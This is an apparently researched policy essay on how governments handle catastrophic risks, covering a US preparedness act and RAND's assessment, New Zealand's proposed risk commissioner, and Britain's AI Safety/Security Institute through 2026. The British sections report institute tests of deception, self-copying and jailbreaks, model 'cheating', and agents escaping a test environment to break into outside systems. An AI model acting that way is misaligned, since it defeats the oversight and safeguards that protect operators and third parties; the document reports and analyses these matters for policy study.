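The second duty is to develop a strategy for keeping Americans supplied with food, water, shelter, basic health care and other necessities after a catastrophe. The department must add it as an annex to each of the federal interagency emergency plans. Planners must assume that power, transport and communications may have failed, that state and local governments are barely working, and that the armed forces cannot help much. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of the annex being added, and Congress must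 get a report within a year of the exercise.

The act sets no deadline for the annex. The later deadlines run from the annex's completion, so a department that postpones it also postpones the exercise and the report. The strategy also covers only relief, and the act does not require anyone to make a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic less likely.

### RAND's assessment

The department gave the assessment to a research centre run for it by RAND, a non-profit institute. According to Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), the report appeared in late October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. The report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), reviewed unclassified research on six hazards. It interpreted "emerging technologies" as AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics.

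They judged consequences in four categories: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and reduced human capability, which includes health and control over one's surroundings. They thought deaths alone would be a poor guide because a disaster that killed relatively few people could still stop civil society from functioning. A simple threshold also produces odd results. One published definition sets it at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, which heart and circulatory disease exceeds every year.

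Their summary of likelihood is uneven, because the evidence is.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen; weak on timing and global effects |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
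| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Pandemic | No figure; natural pandemics likely to increase | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| AI | No figure; "deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues described how each disaster might unfold, step by step, and where someone could intervene, rather than making probabilities their main result. They explain that some of the hazards are new, some last happened in the distant past, and some result from processes that scientists poorly understand. Expert estimates of the odds would not help much, because nobody could place much confidence in them. The probabilities would also rest on such different kinds of evidence that ranking hazards by them would be more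 misleading than informative.

The act asked for a combined 30-year estimate and did not qualify that request with "where reasonably feasible", as it did for individual threats. RAND's list of tasks omits the combined estimate, and its summary contains no such figure. The calculation is easy for the two natural hazards. A supervolcano's yearly chance of 1 in 15,000 becomes about 1 in 500 over 30 years, and the chance for the large asteroid is about 3 in a million. But a combined total would depend almost entirely on assumptions about nuclear war, pandemics and AI, where the evidence is weakest. RAND had good reason not to print a number, though Congress was left without a way to compare the hazards when it sets budgets.

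According to the report, AI could make other catastrophes more likely or worse, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It could also destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, or leave people with little control over their own affairs. How likely these outcomes are depends largely on decisions people have yet to make about AI safety and use. Possible precautions include human oversight of high-risk decisions, the ability to withdraw a system that causes harm, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. The report lists response and recovery measures, such as food stocks and evacuation, for the other five hazards, but marks AI "not applicable" because the ways it might go wrong are too uncertain.

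On pandemics, the team found that human activity is making outbreaks more likely, while scientific advances could make them less severe. The remedies, familiar from earlier cases, are faster development of vaccines and drugs, safer laboratories, less encroachment on wildlife habitats, and more public confidence in the responsible institutions.

The report concludes that global catastrophic risk has grown and will probably keep growing over the next decade. Natural hazards are steady or declining, so the increase comes from human activity. The next assessment is not due until December 2033. A ten-year interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes, because the odds of an eruption hardly change, but it is much too long for AI.

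The reporting duty was still in the Code in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *§823 Report Required*. RAND followed the assessment in 2025 with a study of public opinion about the same hazards, *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*. In March 2025, President Trump ordered a shift of responsibility for disaster preparedness towards states and local governments. The shift may suit floods and storms, but the 2022 act asks federal officials to plan for disasters in which those governments can no longer function.

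### New Zealand's proposed commissioner

New Zealand is a natural place to think about catastrophes because its isolation and farmland give it a better chance than most countries of surviving one. The Commission for the Future, a public body there, published a study of nuclear disaster in 1982, but interest faded.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the health researchers Boyd and Wilson revived the question in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (2021). They complained that the country's 2019 disaster strategy concentrated on natural hazards such as earthquakes and tsunamis. Officials also kept a national risk register, reportedly of 42 risks, but did not publish it. Britain published a version of its own register, but Boyd and Wilson noted that it included nuclear attack and left out nuclear winter, the collapse of harvests when smoke from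 burning cities blocks sunlight.

They wanted a body that would look ahead, gather information from every department, coordinate the response, stay out of party politics, work in public, adapt, and be accountable for the results. They then compared eight options for where to put it. A team in the prime minister's department would be close to power but prone to secrecy. Work in the chief science adviser's office might not last, since its series of reports on risk had stopped when the adviser's term ended and the government changed. A new ministry would answer to a minister.

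Boyd and Wilson chose a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, modelled on New Zealand's environment commissioner and working with a committee of members of parliament. The commissioner would publish a register ranking risks by expected annual harm, commission outsiders to look for flaws in government plans, and check whether departments acted. The proposal resembles the independent statutory body that Hallett later recommended in Britain and ministers declined to create. Its main weakness, which Boyd and Wilson admit, is that governments can ignore a commissioner, as New Zealand's sometimes appear to have done with the environment commissioner.

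The public seems to like the idea. *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,012 adults, weighted to match the population. In the survey, 66% favoured specific government plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and 60% favoured a dedicated commission or agency. Between 8% and 15% were opposed, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure. Trust in scientists was the best predictor of support. Political orientation made no major difference, which is unusual and would help such a body survive a change of government.

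However, two of the three researchers had proposed a commissioner themselves, and approval in a survey is weak support because it does not show that anyone would accept higher taxes for a commissioner or change their vote. The researchers suggest that competing priorities may explain some of the ambivalence.

Officials have adopted parts of this agenda but not its central proposal. The prime minister's department has a National Risk Framework and, in a sign of interest, commissioned a survey in 2024 that found overwhelming support for government responsibility over threats such as new technologies and infrastructure failures. Kerr and colleagues also credit the government with progress in recognising some major hazards, but in September 2025 they were still asking for a national strategy and a dedicated body. They also see farms' dependence on imported fuel as a practical weakness, even though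 the country exports food.

### A handful of thinkers and donors

*Global existential risks*, published in 2023 by the Canadian government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, credits "a handful of influential thinkers and organizations" with making catastrophic risk a subject for governments. It singles out the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, technology billionaires, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. It also warns that scandals around some leading figures and donors could reduce the field's influence and funding. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the largest donors, had collapsed in November 2022. Oxford closed its institute in 2024.

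The paper carries a disclaimer that it may not represent the government's views, so it is better evidence of official curiosity than of Canadian policy. Still, its account of the idea's origins is plausible and consistent with other documents. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance paid for the literature review and survey for UNDRR's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), a United Nations report on what drives global catastrophes. RAND's team thanked Jason Matheny, then RAND's president, for advice and cited his earlier argument that preventing human extinction could be worth a great deal even if the probability is very low.

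New policy ideas normally start with a small group of founders, and that does not make them wrong. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, made the more serious criticism that the field's methods give too much weight to the judgement and values of a few experts. Its leading approach defines existential risk by what humanity might become, which depends on a vision of the future that most people do not share. Its probabilities for unprecedented events are often personal estimates based on little data. If governments took those estimates literally, they might accept drastic measures, such as mass surveillance, to prevent a speculative disaster. Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to use a wider range of methods and the public to help decide which risks to accept.

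The charge applies to part of the New Zealand proposal. Boyd and Wilson, citing Ord, say that human-made dangers probably account for most of the total risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes, figures he called rough personal judgements. A commissioner who used such numbers to rank risks by expected harm would put AI far ahead. But Boyd and Wilson also want citizens' juries and a public register, which would let others challenge the ranking.

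RAND's assessment is less vulnerable, because it avoids such estimates and sets out several ethical views on how much future lives should count. But declining to estimate also has a drawback. Posner's test shows that any budget implies a probability, even if officials never write it down, and a guess hidden in a spending plan is harder to criticise than one published with its reasoning.

### One category or many

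The strongest practical argument for a single category is that different disasters can leave people in the same situation. A nuclear war, a large asteroid and a supervolcano could all darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. A country that has worked out how to feed itself without normal sunlight is better prepared for all three, but a defence ministry, a space agency and a geological survey would each have little reason to do that work. The same argument applies to long power failures and the collapse of local government, which is why the American act's most sensible provision is the one that calls for a single strategy for basic needs.

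The hazards also share causes and affect one another. Willis and colleagues name rapid technological change and weak international cooperation among the main reasons risk is rising. An AI system that helped someone design a pathogen would be a problem for both AI officials and health officials, and each group might leave it to the other.

Prevention, by contrast, is better left to specialised agencies. Deflecting an asteroid, reducing nuclear arsenals, securing a laboratory and testing an AI model require different knowledge and powers, and a general office could do none of them well. Restrictions on AI or biological research may also delay useful discoveries, whereas nobody loses anything if an asteroid misses the Earth. A specialised agency can weigh such losses better, and legislators know whom to question when it fails. Specialised programmes also attract defenders more easily, as BARDA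 did, whereas no industry depends on catastrophic risk in general for its income.

Policy Horizons Canada also describes critics who would rather governments focus on climate change and inequality than on remote disasters. This objection is weaker against food reserves and backup communications, which are useful in ordinary emergencies, than against spending on a danger that may never exist.

A sensible division would leave prevention to the specialised agencies and make a small central office responsible for consequences common to different catastrophes and for risks that no agency covers. AI fits this arrangement least well. RAND could not suggest any measures for recovering from an AI catastrophe, so the case for a general relief strategy hardly applies, and in 2022 no American agency was responsible for preventing such a catastrophe.

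## Britain and AI safety

Britain was the first country to set up a government body to study catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In March 2023 a white paper on AI regulation mentioned existential risk in a single phrase. By November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had held an international summit on frontier AI and founded an AI Safety Institute. The institute has survived two changes of prime minister. Labour promised a law on frontier AI before it won the 2024 election, but the law had not reached Parliament by early December 2026.

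### Before ChatGPT

In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, Boris Johnson's government said it took seriously the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) whose goals did not fit human ones, and promised to work out how to assess that risk. The rest of the ten-year plan was mostly about investment, skills and rules that would not deter business. Ministers made no agency responsible for dealing with the long-term risk.

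*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces British concern about catastrophic AI risk to about 2012, when the London company DeepMind began to produce impressive results. At the time, people who worked on regulation were more interested in bias and discrimination. By 2022 ministers had settled on a light-touch approach, in which existing regulators would deal with AI wherever people used it. The centre's staff advised the government in 2023, so its account is not neutral.

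Britain had plenty of people who could argue for government action on catastrophic risks from AI. Oxford and Cambridge had research institutes on existential risk, and former civil servants had founded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in 2020 to bring extreme risks to ministers' attention. They had fewer remedies to propose. Having outsiders test a model for dangerous abilities before its release was hardly an established practice until OpenAI let a small research group, ARC Evals, examine GPT-4 in early 2023.

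### March to November 2023

Sunak's government published its white paper on March 29. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles in their own fields, and proposed no new law or regulator. They described existential risk as high impact but low probability. The officials who compile the national risk register treat that combination as a reason to plan, but in the white paper ministers proposed only to monitor the risk centrally. A week earlier, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

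On April 13 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, wrote in the Financial Times about the race to build what he called "God-like AI". He warned that it could make humanity obsolete or destroy it, and he wanted governments to slow the companies down, although he had invested in several of them. Eleven days later the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. Ministers had a mainly industrial aim, which was to give Britain its own capability in such models. They copied the format of the Vaccine Taskforce.

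Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street on May 24. The statement issued afterwards listed existential threats among the risks they discussed. On May 30, more than 350 scientists and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The next day, Hayward (2023) wrote in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* that anyone looking to the British government for reassurance would find it "keenly light touch".

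The government's position changed most in June. Sunak announced the summit around the time of his first visit to the White House. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) reports that policymakers were then "in a state of panic" and had only begun to consider a response. On June 12 Sunak said the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. The next day Tony Blair and William Hague, former leaders of opposing parties, jointly published a report calling for a national laboratory to research and test advanced AI. On June 18 Sunak made Hogarth chair of the taskforce. Hogarth shifted its focus to safety, so money that ministers had announced largely for building models went into examining them.

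In September 2023 the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. The taskforce's new advisers included national security figures and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. The government decided that its AI Safety Summit, planned for November, would deal only with frontier AI.

In the last weeks before the summit, Sunak wanted other governments to accept wording that said AI could cause "catastrophic harm", as *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* reported on October 19 (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). A week later, he gave a speech at the Royal Society about people losing control of a superintelligence and possible extinction, according to *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023). He argued that only nation states had the power and legitimacy to protect people, and announced the AI Safety Institute. He also told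 people not to lose sleep over the risk and said he would not rush to regulate.

Delegates met at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed in a declaration that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration included the word "catastrophic", as Sunak had wanted, but set no limits on what anyone could build. On the second day, leading companies and a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed that states should help to test new models before and after release. The countries also commissioned Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science.

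By then frontier AI had four of the five signs of uptake in Britain: a leader's attention, a stated policy, funding and a responsible body. This had taken eight months, but no statute followed.

### Why Britain moved that year

The release of ChatGPT explains when Britain took up AI safety better than it explains why Britain focused on catastrophic risk. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, and millions of voters and ministers could try it for themselves. But every other government saw it too, and most of them did not choose catastrophic risk as their main subject.

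The dates also show that the public letters can explain only part of what the government did. The taskforce had its £100 million five weeks before the extinction statement appeared, and Downing Street had mentioned existential threats six days before it. The statement may still have helped with the summit, which Sunak announced about a week later. He could repeat a warning signed by both eminent scientists and company heads without having to defend a forecast of his own.

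Advisers and think tanks had more influence over what the government did. Hogarth decided what the taskforce was for. Matt Clifford, another technology investor, chaired the government's new research funding agency and helped to prepare the summit. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience lent its head of AI policy to the science department for one day a week. That summer, it also presented Sunak's advisers with a paper on regulating frontier models, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI and people from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The paper discussed licences for the most powerful models.

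But these groups had been making their case for years. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher in the field, doubted in 2023 that they had become better at it and thought instead that the world had got worse. That fits Kingdon's account, since the specialists had kept an argument in circulation until a problem arose that made ministers want one.

Sunak had his own reasons for wanting a summit. The European Union was writing the world's first comprehensive AI law, on which Britain had no vote after Brexit, and the United States had the leading AI companies. In June he said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and hosting a summit was an easy way for a medium-sized country to claim that role. He was also far behind in the polls and short of successes. These motives explain why he held a summit much better than they explain its subject, since a prime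 minister seeking prestige could have hosted one on AI and jobs.

Access to the companies mattered too. DeepMind had its headquarters in London, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). The companies' promise to share their models gave the taskforce work it could start immediately, without a bill or a new regulator, but it also made the government dependent on their goodwill from the start.

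Most likely, ChatGPT ensured that Britain would respond in some way, and a few well-placed advisers made catastrophic risk the focus of that response. Sunak's ambition then determined its scale. If he had picked a different chair in June, Britain might have spent the same £100 million on a national language model.

### Capture and distraction

Critics noted that many of the people involved had links to effective altruism. Donors connected with the movement had funded three of the four partner organisations the taskforce announced in September 2023, and had given $1 million to support the work of one of the taskforce's first researchers. They had also put money into some of the companies. In June, Clifford had told an effective altruism conference that anyone who cared about AI safety should consider joining the government, though he warned that talk of apocalypse seldom persuaded policymakers.

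Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and misuse of personal data. A focus on future models also gave the AI companies a role in policy discussions, because only they were building such models.

The other complaint was capture, in which an industry comes to control the people who are supposed to supervise it. Andrea Miotti, then at the safety company Conjecture, thought effective altruists had grown so close to the AI companies that they had become subservient. Luke Kemp, whose criticism of the field's methods with Carla Zoe Cremer is described above, had objected to placing staff from existential-risk institutes in government. He did not think people with such ties could be seen as fair regulators or scholars.

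The government denied that the movement had this influence and said its policy also covered present risks and benefits. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, replied that many of the groups it funded supported strong regulation that industry opposed. Jess Whittlestone, the adviser on loan from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, said she also worried about companies dominating the discussion and had pressed for more independent experts at the summit.

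Later spending gives the distraction charge some support. The government gave the taskforce £100 million but announced only £10 million to help existing regulators with AI, which the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called "clearly insufficient" in May 2024. Those regulators deal with most of the harms Aitken had in mind. But the taskforce's money was originally for industrial capability, so it might not have gone to the regulators anyway. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a government witness conceded that the taskforce, the institute and the summit had taken so much effort that the government had talked publicly largely about safety. The witness wished it had given innovation equal emphasis, which was not what Aitken wanted.

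The charge of regulatory capture is harder to settle. Critics feared that licences would protect the leading companies from smaller rivals, and a House of Lords inquiry warned the government in early 2024 to guard against this. Britain never introduced licences, and for several years the companies had no binding duties specific to frontier models. This suited them, but it also suited a government that had opposed regulation in March 2023, before most of the advisers arrived. Many of the groups that critics accused of serving the industry wanted a law imposing such duties. These groups seem to have had a great deal of influence over which risk the government studied but little over whether it legislated.

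### What the institute tests

The founding document was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. It would test models, carry out research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its early tests were to cover four areas:

- Misuse: whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, build a weapon or spread disinformation on a large scale.
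- Effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions.
- Safeguards: how easily an attacker could get round the protections that a company had built into its model.
- Loss of control, including whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene.

According to the document, the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for decisions about release.

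The institute is a directorate within a government department, so ministers could close it without asking Parliament. It has been expensive for such a body, with a budget of about £66 million a year by 2025 and more than 100 technical staff. Few governments can pay enough to hire people who might otherwise work at an AI company.

The AI Security Institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. Models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time.

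The biological results came partly from a real laboratory. People without expertise who had a model's help were almost five times more likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus than people who had only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Writing a protocol is only one stage of making a virus, so the figure does not mean that five times as many people could make one. In tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute thought models would still probably fail outside the test environment, and had seen no evidence of one trying to copy itself unprompted.

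Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute also test AI companies' safeguards by looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, but they still succeeded with every system they tested. The increase suggests that companies were fixing weaknesses. It is unclear how much of this was due to the institute, since companies have their own reasons to prevent misuse.

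In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had tested more than 30 models by late April 2026. The institute has since studied what it calls cheating, where a model goes outside its task or breaks rules it has been given. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the results suggest more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging.

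### Getting hold of the models

The AI Safety Institute's access to companies' models was uncertain from the beginning. In spring 2024 POLITICO reported that the institute had been unable to examine some models before release. According to Computer Weekly, this worried the Commons science committee. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access, contrary to what the companies had agreed at Bletchley, and to publish the developer's stated reason.

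Things improved later that year, when the institute and its American counterpart published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute has since signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Companies benefit because government scientists know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a private laboratory cannot easily learn, and because a company can tell customers that the state has tested its model.

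In 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining new American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The companies could not keep their promise to Britain while the block was in place. On October 12, Narayan announced that testing had resumed, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that this followed work with the developers and the US government.

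### From safety to security

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's scientists were studying chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the possibility that AI could undermine human control. He said they were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias or discrimination.

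Kyle kept the 2023 programme's work on the most alarming risks and dropped bias, which had been on the original list of things to test, although the new name sounded like a retreat from Sunak's agenda and he said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". Aitken had feared in 2023 that catastrophic risks would push out everyday ones, and this came closer to happening under Labour than under Sunak. The new name probably helped the institute survive, because it was easier to explain to a Trump administration that disliked talk of AI safety and to a British Treasury that was cutting other budgets.

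### The promised law

Sunak's government had not ruled out legislation. It said it would act if existing measures proved inadequate, if it could not be confident that all relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a commentary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, compared this to putting the matter off until tomorrow.

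Labour went further in its 2024 manifesto and promised binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". During its first year in office, it told the science committee that a law was necessary, that it would shortly consult on one, and that it would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, press reports described a modest bill that would make the companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. In Kingdon's terms, a solution was ready, and the government had a large majority.

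The politics had already begun to change in November 2024, when Patrick Vallance, by then science minister, brought Hassabis to address the cabinet. According to the New Statesman, ministers had spent two months discovering how little money they had, and at this meeting they agreed on the government's commitment to AI. Within a few weeks Starmer had a plan to use AI for economic growth. The government was also asking American companies to invest in Britain, which gave it a reason not to start by regulating them.

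Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 probably strengthened that reason, because ministers also wanted a trade agreement with him. In Parliament, a long dispute between the two Houses over whether companies could train models on copyrighted work took up the time and goodwill available for AI. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Her answer was close to Sunak's white paper. It left room for an exception for a handful of companies, but the government did not propose one.

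LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article by a Labour supporter of regulation, blamed "competing priorities" for the delay. In a Lords debate in June 2026, one speaker cited the view of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on technology and society, that the government's approach was increasingly out of step with public attitudes (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But no British hospital or bank had yet suffered a disaster that anyone could blame on a frontier model, and the institute was getting most of what it asked for, so ministers could believe that the voluntary system worked.

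### Burnham's autumn

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. That month, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, said AI was largely peripheral for Burnham at first. But he gave Narayan a seat at cabinet meetings, and on September 4 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the minister to ask about the Hugging Face attack (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

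In September Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced the most ambitious bill, which would ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as a system that could seriously damage British security because it can displace or bypass human authorities. It would also let the government monitor and restrict the resources needed to build one. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill. Its founder, Miotti, had complained of regulatory capture in 2023. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* considered the bill unlikely to pass, because bills without government support seldom become law. Ministers had rejected a legal "kill switch" for AI models.

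In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should cover. Narayan's speech of October 12 fits that description. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release a system whose risks they could not control. The only legislation he discussed was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, which might in future require reports of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained no new power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She said even the reporting duty might fall only on the victims of an incident, such as hospitals and water companies.

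On November 28, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits, said that a cyberattack had made it take services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that day. The AI Security Institute's directors wrote to him on November 29, and he asked them to publish the letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Henry de Zoete, one of the two named signatories, had been Sunak's adviser on AI in 2023.

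They told Burnham that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that AI able to improve itself without people had come much closer in recent months. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

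Burnham repeated the warning to a committee of senior MPs on November 30. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would rest on human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, though Downing Street did not say how much of it was for the institute. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and to work with the institute, but he did not announce a law requiring them to do so.

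The cyberattack looks like a focusing event, but its role is uncertain. Investigators had not finished, and Burnham said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested that the hackers had used AI tools. An ordinary attack made faster by AI is also quite different from a machine that escapes human control. But that weekend the prime minister faced this more remote danger and a visible failure at the same time, and his own scientists were ready to connect them. Sunak had relied largely on outsiders to make the argument about AI risk in 2023, but by 2026 the state employed people who could support it with test results.

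### Testing without legal powers

The institute's letter is the best evidence of what voluntary access can achieve. Officials who had examined dozens of models could tell a prime minister what they had found rather than repeat companies' claims about themselves. Voluntary access has also given developers outside criticism of their safeguards, and it let Britain start in 2023 rather than after years of drafting legislation.

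MPs from three parties examined the institute's limits in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on November 18. Developers told the committee that they would not release an unsafe model. But Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that they use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe, and that each decides for itself whether its model has crossed them. The MPs listed ten gaps in the law, four of which directly concern the institute's work, and asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session.

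| Task | Position in December 2026 | What the committee wants |
|---|---|---|
| Examining a model before release | The company decides whether to allow it | A legal power to demand access |
| Checking safety claims | Each company judges its own model | Independent verification |
| Learning about incidents | Developers have no general duty to report them | Compulsory reports, including near misses |
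| Stopping a dangerous model | The institute can only advise | A regulator able to halt training, block release or suspend a service |

The committee would give these powers to a new regulator and leave the institute as a scientific body. This seems sensible, because companies' engineers may speak less freely to people who could fine them, and the institute would be much less useful if it learned only what the law obliged companies to hand over.

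A British law would have limited reach because most frontier developers are in the United States or China. The strongest penalty available would often be to keep a model off the British market, and a company might accept that and release the model elsewhere. Parliament also could not have overruled the Trump administration when it stopped American companies from sharing their models. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs both the United States and China to take part.

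Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder for Britain to regulate. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models from Chinese developers performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than it had measured through most of 2025. If a regulator kept a dangerous closed model off the market, a comparable open model might be available in less than a year, and no company or government could then recall every copy.

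## The United States and AI risk from 2023 to 2026

Most of the companies that build frontier AI are American, so the US government could do more about its risks than any other government. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report on their most powerful models. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and in June 2026 he signed a new order inviting companies to show such models to the government before release. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, although California, New York and Illinois had.

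### Biden's order

American officials became alarmed in the same months as British ones. On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House. Twelve days later Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. In July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned senators more specifically that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks.

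The White House began with voluntary commitments, which needed no vote in Congress. Biden secured them from leading developers in July and September 2023. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes this voluntary approach as common in federal AI policy. The companies said they would test models for biological and cyber risks before release and tell governments about dangers they found. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it.

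Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work on an executive order. He told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a new *Mission: Impossible* film, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and had found more to worry about. Like the books that Clinton and Bush read, the film makes a good story but explains little of the policy. Harris had already met the companies two months before its release.

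Specialists supplied the order's content. POLITICO reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped draft its reporting rules. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House, and Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, partly for research on AI. As in Britain, a small network of people with proposals ready ensured that the government's response covered catastrophic risk.

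Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Most of it concerned discrimination, jobs, privacy, immigration and the government's own use of AI. The order addressed catastrophic risk through its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could seriously endanger security or public health. Such a model might make it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception.

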